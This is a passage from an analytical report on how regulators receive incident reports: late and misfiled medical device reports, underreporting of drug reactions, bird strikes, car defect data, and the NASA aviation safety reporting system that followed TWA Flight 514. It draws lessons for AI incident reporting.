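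Ignorance of that kind causes underreporting, and changing who receives the reports will not fix it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that found underreporting strongly related to what health professionals knew and believed. A regulator that only opens a direct channel should probably expect underreporting like that of adverse drug reactions.

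### Why so many bird strikes get reported

Collisions between aircraft and wildlife, mostly birds, seem to be reported unusually often, at least for commercial aircraft at airports certificated for passenger service. *Managing the Risks* (Mendonca, Keller and Wang, 2017) cites an estimate by the biologist Richard Dolbeer that 91% of those strikes now get reported. His overall figure for 2009 to 2013 was 47%, up from 42% in the preceding five years, according to Aviation Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015).

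Wei and Heim use the 91% to argue for accepting AI incident reports from many kinds of people. Most strike reports came through one central system run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but at least ten other systems contributed. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) shows that recent reports also came from several groups. Of the 22,372 strikes reported in 2024, airport staff reported 63%, pilots 18% and air traffic controllers 10%. The FAA received more than one type of report for 16% of the strikes.

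Estimates of this kind can rest on strong assumptions. Dolbeer (2009), in *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1*, estimated without any independent list of strikes that 39% were reported from 2004 to 2008. He assumed that 27 airports with well-established wildlife programmes reported every strike, and that every other certificated airport had the same true strike rate. Those 27 airports reported 29.23 strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings. The average reported rate across all the airports, weighted by traffic, was 11.29, which is 39% of 29.23.

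Either assumption could be wrong. Airports may set up wildlife programmes because they have more birds, in which case the others have fewer strikes to report and their reporting is better than it looks. Or the 27 airports may also have missed strikes, which would make the 39% too high. The 2025 figures give some sign that they did. Commercial aircraft at 338 certificated airports averaged 41.29 reported strikes per 100,000 movements in 2024, well above the rate Dolbeer assumed was complete, although his rate also included private aircraft, which have fewer reported strikes. Since 2000 the rate of damaging strikes has hardly changed, while the average weight of the birds reported has fallen by 64%. The most likely explanation is that people now report small birds they used to ignore.

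Dolbeer also made a direct comparison, which is stronger evidence. An engine manufacturer gave him its record of birds sucked into engines, and he looked for each event in the FAA's database. He found 128 of 299 (43%) for 1990 to 1994 and 247 of 297 (83%) for 2004 to 2008. A bird in an engine is harder to overlook than one that bounces off a wing, so the reporting rate for engine strikes should be higher than the rate for all strikes. It would also be too high if the manufacturer had passed some of its records to the FAA.

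The many overlapping channels probably helped, but bird strikes are also easy to report for other reasons. They often leave a carcass on the runway, so airport staff can report a strike that no pilot noticed. Nobody has to admit a mistake, which may be why smaller airports seem to report damaging strikes more readily than harmless ones, whereas the hospitals in the GAO survey reported injuries less readily. Reporting is voluntary for pilots and airports, but since January 2012 air traffic staff have had to report every bird strike they learn of. Federal wildlife biologists were also helping 764 airports by 2008, up from 42 in 1991.

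Reporting also varied widely among organisations using the same system. From 2004 to 2008, the 13 largest airlines ranged from 6.31 to 59.82 reported strikes per 100,000 movements. Some of that ninefold spread must reflect where they flew, since their rates of damaging strikes varied about as much. But these airlines all had the same reporting channels, so the reporting route alone can't explain the gap between 91% for bird strikes and under 1% for hospital devices.

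## Audits of device makers' reports: lateness, misfiling and missing facts

Incident reports can reach the regulator months late, in the wrong category, or without the details needed to act on them. These faults are easier to study than missing reports because the evidence is in the regulator's own files. According to Schneider (2025), in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*, manufacturers send more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database. An audit of MAUDE therefore mostly examines what manufacturers wrote and when they sent it.

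### How late the reports are

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined the 4,432,548 initial reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between 1 September 2019 and 31 December 2022. The reports covered 13,587 deaths, 1,552,268 injuries and 2,866,693 malfunctions. For each report, the researchers counted the days from the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event to the date the FDA received the report, and classed anything over 30 days as late.

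| Days from the maker learning of the event to the FDA receiving the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or fewer | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the maker's date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months. The late reports included 1,004 deaths. Makers reported about 7% of deaths and 14% of malfunctions late, which suggests that they gave some priority to the worst events. But they did not prioritize the riskiest products. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices.

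Between 13.5% and 29% of reports were late, depending on how many of the undated ones makers sent on time. Everhart and colleagues concluded that makers had not "demonstrably" met the deadline for nearly a third of reports, a wording that allows for some undated reports having been on time. In its press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, BMJ Group wrote that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that total includes the undated ones. The researchers showed that about 600,000 were late, or 16% of those with usable dates.

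A missing date also makes the deadline hard to enforce, because the FDA can't show that a report is late without knowing when the 30 days began. Some of the invalid dates implied that the FDA had received the report before the maker knew of the event. A maker could hide a delay by leaving the date out, though nobody has shown that makers do this deliberately.

Even the valid dates come from the makers, so a company that entered a date later than the true one would look punctual. The measure also ignores any time that passed before the maker heard about the event, such as the hospital's 14 days in the pump case. The database doesn't show which reports fell under the five-day rule, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, so an urgent report that arrived on day 29 would count as on time.

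*Evaluation of reporting trends in the MAUDE Database* (Mishali, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives average reporting delays for 1991 to 2022. Makers took an average of 80 days to report a death and 89 to report a malfunction. Most reports could still have been on time, because a few very late ones can raise an average substantially. If 90 reports out of 100 take 20 days and the other ten take 620, the average is 80. For deaths, hospitals averaged 46 days and distributors 40, but hospitals have only ten working days to report a death, so they did no better than makers relative to their own deadline.

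### A few firms and large batches

Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%) together accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. Thirteen devices accounted for about half. Late reports also tended to arrive in batches. Schneider describes a glucose monitor that accounted for 7% of the late reports in the study, or roughly 42,000. Its maker sent other reports on the device on time throughout the period, then sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the product. This could mislead a regulator more than receiving no reports would, because FDA staff who saw a steady flow of reports had little reason to suspect that others were missing.

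In an interview for AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Everhart said the batches suggested that makers "might be sitting on this information, maybe not in a nefarious way". Becton Dickinson's explanation suggests no bad intent. The company told MedTech Dive that its reports were not delayed customer complaints but came from a review of 2 million service records dating from 2018, which it carried out after an inspection in March 2020.

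That doesn't excuse the delay, because the company already had the records, but it does change how to read the ranking. The audit can only measure delays in reports that eventually arrived, so a company that searches its old files and reports what it finds will look much less punctual than one that never searches.

Backlogs have continued since the study period. The Capitol Forum's *Maude Monthly* said Byte, a Dentsply subsidiary that made dental aligners for home use, was still reporting a large backlog of injuries and malfunctions more than three months after Dentsply withdrew the product. In June 2026, The Capitol Forum reported another backlog for Abbott's glucose monitors.

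Everhart and colleagues accept that some delay may occur because makers need time to verify an event and gather information. That is a reasonable explanation for a report that arrives on day 40 but a much weaker one after day 180, especially since a maker can file what it knows and send a supplement later.

The figures give some support to keeping the manufacturer-first route and enforcing the deadline. Makers filed 84% of the dated reports on time, so the deadline is achievable. A regulator could have cut the share of all reports known to be late from 13.5% to about 6% by getting the three companies with the most late reports to file on time.

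However, those firms' share of the late reports partly reflects their size. Medical Device Network gives an average late rate of 23.4% per manufacturer. That average counts every firm equally and is well above the rate for all reports combined, so firms that file fewer reports must tend to be late more often. Action against Becton Dickinson would do little for patients whose implants came from those smaller filers.

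Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to use its existing powers, which range from warning letters to seizure of products and criminal prosecution. They also suggest making the notification date compulsory and publishing a list of the makers or devices with the most late reports. But the FDA may not have enough staff for this. It laid off about 180 people from its device centre in February 2025, though it later took some back. Everhart expected the cuts to fall mainly on monitoring products already on sale, because fees from manufacturers pay for the staff who review new ones.

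Enforcing the existing reporting deadline also depends on knowing when the maker learned of an injury, and for most serious injuries the maker is the only source for that date. If hospitals copied their injury reports to the FDA, the agency would have an independent date, which would make the deadline easier to enforce even if nobody there read the hospital's account of what happened.

### Deaths filed as something else

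The event type the sender picks matters because death is the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report. In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse*, Lalani and colleagues (2021) looked for deaths that senders had filed under other categories.

Researchers used software to search the text of MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases such as "patient died" and "patient expired". Of the 290,141 reports it found, senders had filed 151,145 as deaths and the other 139,000 or so under another category or none. Many of the second group would be false alarms, so the researchers read a random sample of 1,000 reports not filed as deaths. The patient had died in 23% of them. At that rate, the whole group would contain about 31,552 misfiled deaths, or 17% of all the deaths the search found.

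The 17% figure probably overstates how often senders broke the rules. They must file a report as a death if the device may have contributed to it or if the cause is unknown. If a patient's pump failed in March and she died of cancer in June, filing the report as a malfunction would be correct, even if the narrative mentioned her death. The figure also undercounts deaths, because the search could only find those that somebody had written down.

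In most of these cases the company probably wasn't trying to hide the death, since it described the death in the narrative. Carelessness or a narrow reading of "contributed" is a more plausible explanation. The FDA could catch many of these errors without changing the reporting route, by running a similar search on each new report and having someone read the ones it flags.

### Six million reports outside the public database

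The FDA kept the largest known group of device reports out of public view. In July 1997 it offered makers of certain devices an exemption that let them send quarterly summaries instead of individual reports, which became the alternative summary reporting programme. The FDA's *Summary Reporting Approval for Adverse Events* (1997) said the change would not harm the agency's ability to monitor events and react to them. By the time the FDA closed the programme in June 2019, it had granted 108 exemptions and received more than six million reports under them, according to MedTech Dive.

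Summarising reports had some merit, because a serious signal is hard to find among thousands of reports of a familiar problem. But the summaries went into an internal database, so doctors who searched MAUDE didn't see them. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* revealed in 2019 that the programme had taken in at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016. The products it covered included surgical staplers. After seeing one malfunction, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

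The alternative summary reporting programme covered injuries as well as malfunctions. RAPS's *FDA to end alternative summary reporting* cites FDA data showing 45,000 malfunction reports and more than 190,000 injury reports in the first nine months of 2018. Makers eventually reported more than 350,000 apparent breast implant injuries in summary form, according to *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The FDA said the programme's data from 2017 onwards were already in its MAUDE database, apart from spreadsheets on silicone breast implants.

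The FDA had agreed to this arrangement and received the reports, so the makers were not deceiving it. The arrangement mainly kept information from surgeons, patients and researchers. The FDA probably learned less as well, because a line in a quarterly spreadsheet carries less detail than a full report and outsiders couldn't point out patterns the agency had missed. Having hospitals report directly to the FDA would not have prevented any of this if the agency had stored those reports in the same place.

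Summary reporting continued after 2019. A separate programme lets makers of many devices report malfunctions in quarterly summaries. The FDA traced the idea to an agreement with industry over the fees companies pay the agency. Kenner reports that the FDA also allowed other summary reporting through exemptions it never announced. Of the summary reports examined in the *BMJ* study he describes, 38% gave the device problem as "insufficient information".

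The form may have caused some of the counting problems. Makers filing malfunction summaries used to type the number of events between two tags in the narrative, where a simple count of reports would miss it. In August 2024, the FDA told them to tick a "Summary Report" box and enter the number in its own field (FDA, 2024). This makes the total easier to extract, but it will still be wrong if the maker enters the wrong number.

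### Whether the form can describe an algorithm's failure

Medical software rarely appears in MAUDE. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports on software-only products among 5.1 million reports for 2015 to 2019. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) looked at 823 devices that use AI, including ones with hardware, and found 943 reports between 2010 and 2023.

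Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. The four most reported product types in Babic and colleagues' table made up 82% of reports, so the table doesn't support their statement that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%. Most of the AI devices had no reports.

Reports on AI devices leave out more than reports on other devices. The date of the event was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for devices generally, and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 13%. None recorded where the event happened. Location is missing from 90% of all device reports too, but it matters more for AI because an algorithm that works well in one hospital can do badly with another hospital's patients. The makers aren't always to blame for the gaps, since one customer refused to help the company troubleshoot and another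 never replied.

Babic and colleagues also found reports that seemed to be in the wrong category. Both reports filed as deaths described patients whose deaths were apparently unrelated to the device, the reverse of the error that Lalani and colleagues studied. A third example is less convincing, because the company, HeartFlow, seems to have been right to file an injury report. Its heart scan analysis had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, and it filed the report before tracing the error to an analyst. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" inaccurate because the software hadn't failed, but user error counts under the FDA's rules.

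Some failures of an algorithm are harder to catch because they don't show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that puts the chance of disease at 80% for each of 100 patients. If the tool is accurate, about 20 will be healthy, so a doctor who sees one healthy patient has no reason to report anything. If only 30 have the disease, the tool is badly wrong, but that doctor sees the same result. The error appears only when someone compares predictions with outcomes across the whole group.

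The form fails to capture several other problems in the same way. A tool can become less accurate as the mix of patients changes, or perform worse for one ethnic group while doing well on average. Doctors may find a triage tool useless and ignore it. Makers are supposed to report malfunctions that could injure a particular patient, and none of these problems is obviously one.

The form does work for software failures that someone can see. For instance, two reports on a patient-monitoring platform described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff. The FDA also has suitable codes for many such cases. In FDA data on reports received from May to September 2026, the most common problem code, for incorrect or imprecise results, was used 161,618 times, and "Computer Software Problem" was used 9,388 times. But a code for an incorrect result doesn't show whether the algorithm, the sensor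 or the blood sample was at fault. In another 14,605 cases, the sender chose the code that means no appropriate term is available.

Recalls give a rough check on what the reports miss. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices, of which makers had recalled 43. Only 14 of those 43 had a report in MAUDE, so anyone relying on it would have had no warning about the other 29. Seven of the 29 appeared in safety notices from 18 European countries, and 22 appeared in neither source. As with the device recalls that the GAO examined, some of these companies may have found the defect before it affected a patient. The researchers also matched records by maker and device names, which can miss some reports.

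Babic and colleagues propose that makers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or if the conditions of use have changed. The update would also cover the tool's performance, including whether it treats similar patients alike. Makers would still control the account, but reports sent directly by ward staff wouldn't solve the problem either, because staff also see one patient at a time. Checking the predictions requires outcomes from hospital records, which the maker may not have access to. For this kind of failure, requiring someone to compare predictions with outcomes matters more than who hears first.

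### The FDA's new database

In March 2026 the FDA launched its Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single platform to replace seven databases. The FDA planned to move device reports into it by the end of May and publish them in real time. The old device database, MAUDE, seems to have stayed in use after that, since The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) came out in mid-July.

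MAUDE's public search covers about ten years of device reports. Morgan Lewis expects the new system to go back to 1986 and to include tools for sorting and charting the reports. These changes would make it easier for outsiders to spot batches of late reports. The platform also takes in consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions, so FDA staff could more easily compare a maker's account with someone else's. However, the FDA has dropped some of the codes that makers use to describe events, which may make comparisons with earlier years harder.

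Real-time publication only begins once the FDA has a report, so it can't shorten the months that some makers take to send one.

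## How reports on the same products differ by sender

Researchers have compared what different senders tell the same regulator about the same kinds of product. They have done this for devices, drugs and cars, and each time the makers' reports differed from other people's. These comparisons give some idea of how someone else would have described an event, which an audit of makers' reports can't show, though it can find late filings and empty fields. The differences may come from bias, but the senders may also know different things or hear about different incidents.

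### Two true accounts of one injury

Framing is the sender's choice of a report's category, stated cause and wording, and of which facts to leave out. It differs from omission, where the regulator gets no report. Checking whether incidents in outside records also appear in the regulator's files can reveal omissions but not framing, because a framed incident appears in both. To detect framing, the regulator needs a second account of the same event.

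The two reports below are invented, and describe the infusion pump that stopped while treating a patient with sepsis.

| | Hospital's report (invented) | Maker's report (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Event type | Injury | Injury |
| Problem code | Pumping Stopped | Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem |
| Narrative | The pump stopped without an alarm. Because the drug stopped, the patient's blood pressure collapsed and she needed resuscitation. | A patient with severe sepsis had a drop in blood pressure during an infusion. The returned pump passed all tests. |

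Every statement in both reports could be true, but an analyst who read only the hospital's would suspect the pump, and one who read only the maker's would suspect the sepsis. The hospital's "because" identifies the pump as the cause, while the maker's "during" leaves the illness as the most likely explanation. A search for stopped pumps would find only the hospital's report. The maker's report also omits the silent alarm, perhaps only because nobody on the ward mentioned it. The hospital isn't neutral either, since a faulty pump would let it avoid questions about its staff.

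Only an analyst with both reports would have reason to ask whether the hospital's technician had replaced the battery before the maker tested the pump. A single MAUDE record can contain parts of both accounts because it has one field for a description of the event and another for the manufacturer's comments, as *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* explains. But when the maker files the report, it fills in both fields.

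### Hospitals and makers on device faults

In *Understanding Variation Among Medical Device Reporting Sources*, Mishali, Sheffer and colleagues compared the reports that manufacturers, distributors, and hospitals and other care facilities sent to MAUDE between 2005 and 2022. They looked at whether the sender had indicated a product problem and which problem codes it had chosen, grouping the codes as device, user, clinical or unknown.

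Hospitals indicated a product problem in 56.7% of their reports, and makers did so in 29.2%. Makers' codes fell into the unknown group 32% of the time, compared with 11.4% for hospitals. Hospitals chose codes for user problems 30.8% of the time, compared with about 12% for makers, a figure found by subtracting the makers' other three groups from the total. The makers' lower share of product problems and higher share of unknowns would fit a reluctance to blame their own products, but companies trying to shift the blame would probably have cited user problems more often than hospitals did.

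Part of the gap probably comes from which cases each sender reports. Hospitals normally have to send the FDA only reports of deaths, so staff send many of their other reports by choice, perhaps because they already suspect the device. Makers have to report events even when suspicion of the device is weak.

The mix of products also affects these rates. Distributors indicated a product problem in 2.7% of their reports, but 89% of all their reports concerned one type of dental implant, compared with 7.6% of makers' reports. Even if makers had never indicated a product problem with that implant, their rate for everything else would be only 31.6%, so dental implants can't explain the gap between makers and hospitals. Other products might, since makers reported most often on infusion pumps, and hospitals on the tubing sets that carry fluids into veins.

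Someone who reads mainly manufacturers' reports will therefore see fewer product faults and more unexplained events than someone who reads mainly hospitals' reports. It is still uncertain whether manufacturers and hospitals describe the same event differently. Comparing the hospital's record of an event with the manufacturer's would be a better test.

### Missing facts in drug reports

American patients and doctors can report a drug's side effects directly to the FDA or tell the company, which must then report them. Moore and colleagues at the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a non-profit, compared the two routes using 847,039 reports from 2013 and 2014. According to Pharmafile, they counted a report as "reasonably complete" if it gave the patient's age and sex and the date of the event. 85% of the serious reports sent directly met this modest standard, compared with 49.4% of those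 from manufacturers. Manufacturers had collected and written more than 96% of all the reports.

A missing date makes it harder to establish a link with the drug, because an analyst can't check whether the reaction began after the patient took it. Unlike "during", a missing date doesn't steer the reader towards a conclusion.

Drug Topics reported that no manufacturer matched the 85% completeness rate of direct reports, and that at four companies 15% or fewer of the reports were complete. Since all these companies have much the same interest in how their reports read, the wide spread among them suggests that their procedures, or the effort they put into following up, matter a good deal.

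In *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025), Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues made a similar comparison in Canada and the UK. The British data came from the Yellow Card scheme, which takes reports from patients, carers, clinicians and companies. To keep the products similar, the researchers used only reports on three classes of diabetes drug. They had 17,897 reports from 2014 to 2023, of which 13,613 were British.

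| Information present | Canada: consumers | Canada: clinicians | Canada: companies | UK: consumers | UK: clinicians | UK: companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 87.3% | 96.8% | 61.5% | 83.4% | 81.5% | 50.3% |
| Outcome | 75.8% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| How the patient took the drug | 80.0% | 74.1% | 45.2% | 39.2% | 48.6% | 32.6% |
| Every field studied | 53% | 49% | 15% | 38% | 47% | 21% |

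Dedefo and colleagues suggest two innocent reasons for the gaps in companies' reports. Regulators' forms include standard questions that companies may not ask, and companies must forward what they hear even if it is incomplete. The cases may also differ. Someone who fills in a regulator's form has decided to report and probably has the details to hand, whereas a company may learn of a reaction during a phone call about something else. According to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, one drug maker has explained that its patient support programme brings in many reports.

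The row for outcomes suggests that the design of the form affects what companies report. Companies gave the outcome in every British report but in fewer than half of the Canadian ones. They presumably have the same interest in the answer in both countries, so the most likely explanation is that the British system requires an entry. A compulsory field might therefore fill some gaps without changing how reports are routed, although a sender that doesn't know the answer may enter "unknown".

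American drug reports still have large gaps. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* (2025), a second paper by the same team, examined 269,763 reports to the FDA on these diabetes drugs from 2014 to 2023. Only 51% included the patient's age and 50% the date of the event. Among serious reports, 68% included the age and 61% the date. These figures combine all senders, but consumers were the original source of 58% of the reports. If companies still send nearly all American reports, much of what the FDA reads about these drugs consists of patients' accounts written up by companies.

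### What patients report that clinicians don't

Patients are useful to a regulator mainly if they report things it wouldn't otherwise hear. Dedefo and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 11 studies of reactions in hospital patients. Seven of the studies compared patients' reports with medical records, and 6% to 66% of the reactions patients described were missing from the records. The other four compared patients with healthcare professionals who reported voluntarily, and the professionals had missed 11% to 35%.

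These differences seem to reflect what each sender knows more than bias. A doctor may see a patient for ten minutes, while the patient knows how they slept, whether they felt dizzy on the stairs and when it began. But a patient can mistake a symptom of the illness for an effect of the drug, so the drug may not have caused some of these additional reactions. The wide ranges also make it hard to predict how much any one scheme would gain.

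Patients' reports don't seem much harder to use than professionals' reports. In a Dutch study that Dedefo and colleagues describe, 54% of patients' reports had clinical information good enough to assess whether the drug was responsible, compared with 63% of professionals'. The larger problem is that few patients report directly. In the diabetes drug comparison, patients sent 7% of the British reports and 4% of the Canadian ones.

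### Car owners' complaints and car makers' data

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, receives reports from car owners and manufacturers separately. Owners can complain through its website or hotline at any time. Manufacturers send "early warning" data every quarter, including counts of complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims, along with individual records of death and injury claims. *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) notes that the manufacturers' data reach NHTSA at least a quarter after the harm occurred.

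*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, audits how NHTSA used both sources. Manufacturers had to fit incidents into 24 broad codes, although an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. A manufacturer could file a fault in a seat-mounted air bag part under air bags, seats or the electrical system. NHTSA analysts left the decision to manufacturers that asked which code to use.

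Owners were no better at identifying the part that failed. They chose from a list of 18 parts, and the employee who first screened complaints estimated that 50% to 75% named the wrong ones. About a quarter of complaints lacked enough information to show whether there was a safety concern. Owners have little reason to hide which part failed, so a wrong category alone is weak evidence of bias.

Errors are better evidence of self-serving framing when they all go in the same direction. NHTSA staff told the auditors that some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" in technical reports and used phrases such as "strange odor" instead. Honest confusion would sometimes produce the opposite mistake, with a harmless smell reported as a fire. This is the clearest sign of self-serving framing in any of these comparisons, but the auditors relied on what staff told them and didn't count how often it happened.

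The audit also describes a manufacturer that left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA staff phoned the company in late 2011 or early 2012 about inconsistencies, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company reported the omission itself in October 2014. NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it to check early warning data. Its defects director said the office relied on the "honor system".

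NHTSA relied mainly on owners' complaints to spot defects, despite the errors in them. Its investigative chiefs considered the manufacturers' incident counts of little use because companies categorised incidents so inconsistently. Four of the eight specialist screeners said they were less likely to rely on manufacturers' data because it arrived late. The technical reports on individual failures were more valuable because they could give investigators a specific engineering reason to open a case, but they ranged from a few lines about a customer's complaint to a full analysis of the cause and the repair.

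But NHTSA struggled to review the complaints owners sent. It received nearly 78,000 in 2014, or about 330 per working day, and one employee screened them all in roughly half his working time, which allows about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. He passed on about 10%, and the auditors found no assurance that anyone would look at the rest again. Receiving accounts from both owners and the manufacturer also doesn't guarantee that anyone will connect them. Both had described the GM ignition switch defect to NHTSA years before the 2014 recall. The title of a follow-up audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), indicates that the agency still had not finished reforming its analysis.

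### Which sender to ask about what

A regulator can rely on each sender for what that sender is in a position to know, without deciding which is more honest in general. The user knows the circumstances and the harm, including harm that appears weeks later. A clinician can add the patient's other illnesses and treatments. The maker knows the design and can use its sales figures to work out a failure rate.

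However, the manufacturer may not share its sales figures. In *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility*, a study of magnetic spinal rods for children, researchers found 1,016 adverse events but couldn't get the number of patients from the manufacturer. They estimated 6,000 patients from an older figure, which implies about one event for every six children. They also found it hard to extract clinical information from MAUDE because manufacturers had sent most of the reports. When reports go through the manufacturer first, the regulator can therefore lack both what the user knows about the harm and what the manufacturer knows about the failure rate.

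### Duplicates and noise

Collecting reports from several senders also makes injuries harder to count. Suppose two products are used equally. Product A injures ten people, and the hospital, the maker and the patient each report every injury. Product B injures 20 people, but only its maker reports them. The regulator has 30 records for A and 20 for B, so the safer product looks worse. Several reports can also look like independent confirmation when they aren't. If a patient tells both the regulator and the company about a reaction, and the company files its own report, both of the regulator's records come from the same patient's account.

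In their study of FDA drug reports, Dedefo and colleagues treated two reports as duplicates if they had the same case number, or if nine other fields matched exactly, including the drug, the reaction, the patient's age and the date. A rule like this can miss a duplicate when one sender leaves out a date that the other supplies, or when the senders describe the event differently. The two invented pump reports have different problem codes, so a rule that required matching codes would count them as two injuries. The differences that make a second report useful can therefore also prevent it from being recognised as a duplicate.

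Overlapping reports are harder to spot in aggregated data. Damavandi and Astvansh expect owners' complaints and manufacturers' data to overlap, since one crash can appear in both. But NHTSA can't trace a manufacturer's quarterly count to particular vehicles without asking the manufacturer for more information, so it can't readily tell how many of those incidents it already knows about. If each party included a shared incident number in its report, the regulator could match the reports without guessing from their contents.

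## What changed when reporting rules changed

Manufacturers' reports differ from other people's, but that difference can't show what would happen if a regulator changed the reporting route. Rule changes provide better evidence, because researchers can compare what the same regulator received before and after. Since the 1970s, regulators in aviation, medicine and road safety have changed who must report, or to whom. The number of reports has usually increased afterwards, but it is much harder to establish whether the regulators found more hazards.

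### The warning before TWA Flight 514

In October 1974, air traffic control cleared a United Airlines crew for an approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington. The captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, although a higher minimum applied until he was closer to the airport. The crew landed safely, realised the mistake afterwards and reported it to a safety programme that United had started that January. On 1 December the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

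The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, which the FAA (2022) has put online, describes how the airline handled the October warning. A company representative spoke to FAA staff in the Dulles tower. He understood that controllers would clear later flights for this approach about 30 nautical miles out and monitor them on radar when time allowed. The airline also showed the chart to several of its pilots, who all read it correctly. It decided it did not need to make a recommendation to the FAA, and it warned only its own crews.

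United doesn't seem to have hidden anything. It checked whether the chart was confusing and got a reassuring answer, probably because a pilot studying a chart on the ground has more time to think than a pilot descending through cloud. The TWA captain noticed a 3,400-foot minimum on the chart but decided it didn't apply to him. United had told its crews to review the other minimum altitudes before descending, so its notice might have saved Flight 514 if TWA's pilots had received it.

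However, the FAA already knew about the underlying problem. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967. In July 1970, TWA wrote to the FAA about clearances that gave no altitude, and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA issued a notice cautioning its controllers that December, but cancelled it six months later. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to resolve the confusion among the factors that contributed to the crash. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) also says that the FAA "was notified of the circumstances" of United's near miss.

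The United crew's report went to their company first, which explains why pilots at other airlines didn't hear the warning, but not why the FAA left the procedure unchanged. The FAA had failed to fix the problem for years, and a direct report from the crew would have given it one more example.

### How NASA became the recipient

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA opened its own reporting programme in spring 1975, but it ran for about a year "without result" (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). Most aviation organisations opposed it. They believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data their members had supplied for an earlier study of near collisions.

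The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*). By the late 1990s the annual total had risen from about 3,000 to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*.

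This is unusually good evidence that the recipient matters, because publicity can't easily explain it. The crash was even fresher in pilots' minds in 1975, when the FAA's own programme was struggling. But the recipient wasn't the only change. The FAA also negotiated promises of immunity and anonymity with groups representing pilots, controllers and others, and these groups agreed to recommend the system to their members.

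Before giving their support, those groups had the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft removed from the database. That was a substantial concession, since nobody can use a database without models to find out that one model fails more often than others. The restriction on models evidently didn't last, because NASA was issuing alerts about particular aircraft types by 1996.

Originally, if one person reported an incident in time, the FAA waived disciplinary action against everyone involved, except in cases such as crimes and accidents. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending this immunity because it interfered with enforcement. The president of a pilots' association called the plan "a return to ignorance", and Bond compromised. Today the waiver protects only a person who files a report. Reporting has still grown enormously, so immunity for everyone involved probably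 wasn't essential, but the growth doesn't show how many pilots would report with no protection.

### What NASA does with a report

If the United captain filed his report under the current rules, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA would first check whether it described a crime or an accident. The system doesn't protect people who report either, and NASA passes their reports to the authorities with the names still attached. The captain's near miss was neither. An analyst could contact him to clear up any uncertainty, and NASA would then return the part of the form that identifies him, stamped with the time, and keep no copy. After that, it would delete anything else that might identify him or the other people in the report.

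If a hazard seemed urgent, NASA would send the FAA and other interested parties an alert without names. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA doesn't let its analysts hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

The captain would need the returned slip if the FAA learned of his descent from someone else, such as a controller. The FAA can't use his report against him, but it can act on independent evidence. It could still find that he had broken a rule, but it would not fine him or suspend his licence if he met four conditions:

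- he reported within ten days of the violation, or of when he should have known about it
- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA had not found him in violation during the preceding five years

The FAA can keep enforcing its rules without using the reports as evidence. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine are less likely to volunteer information.

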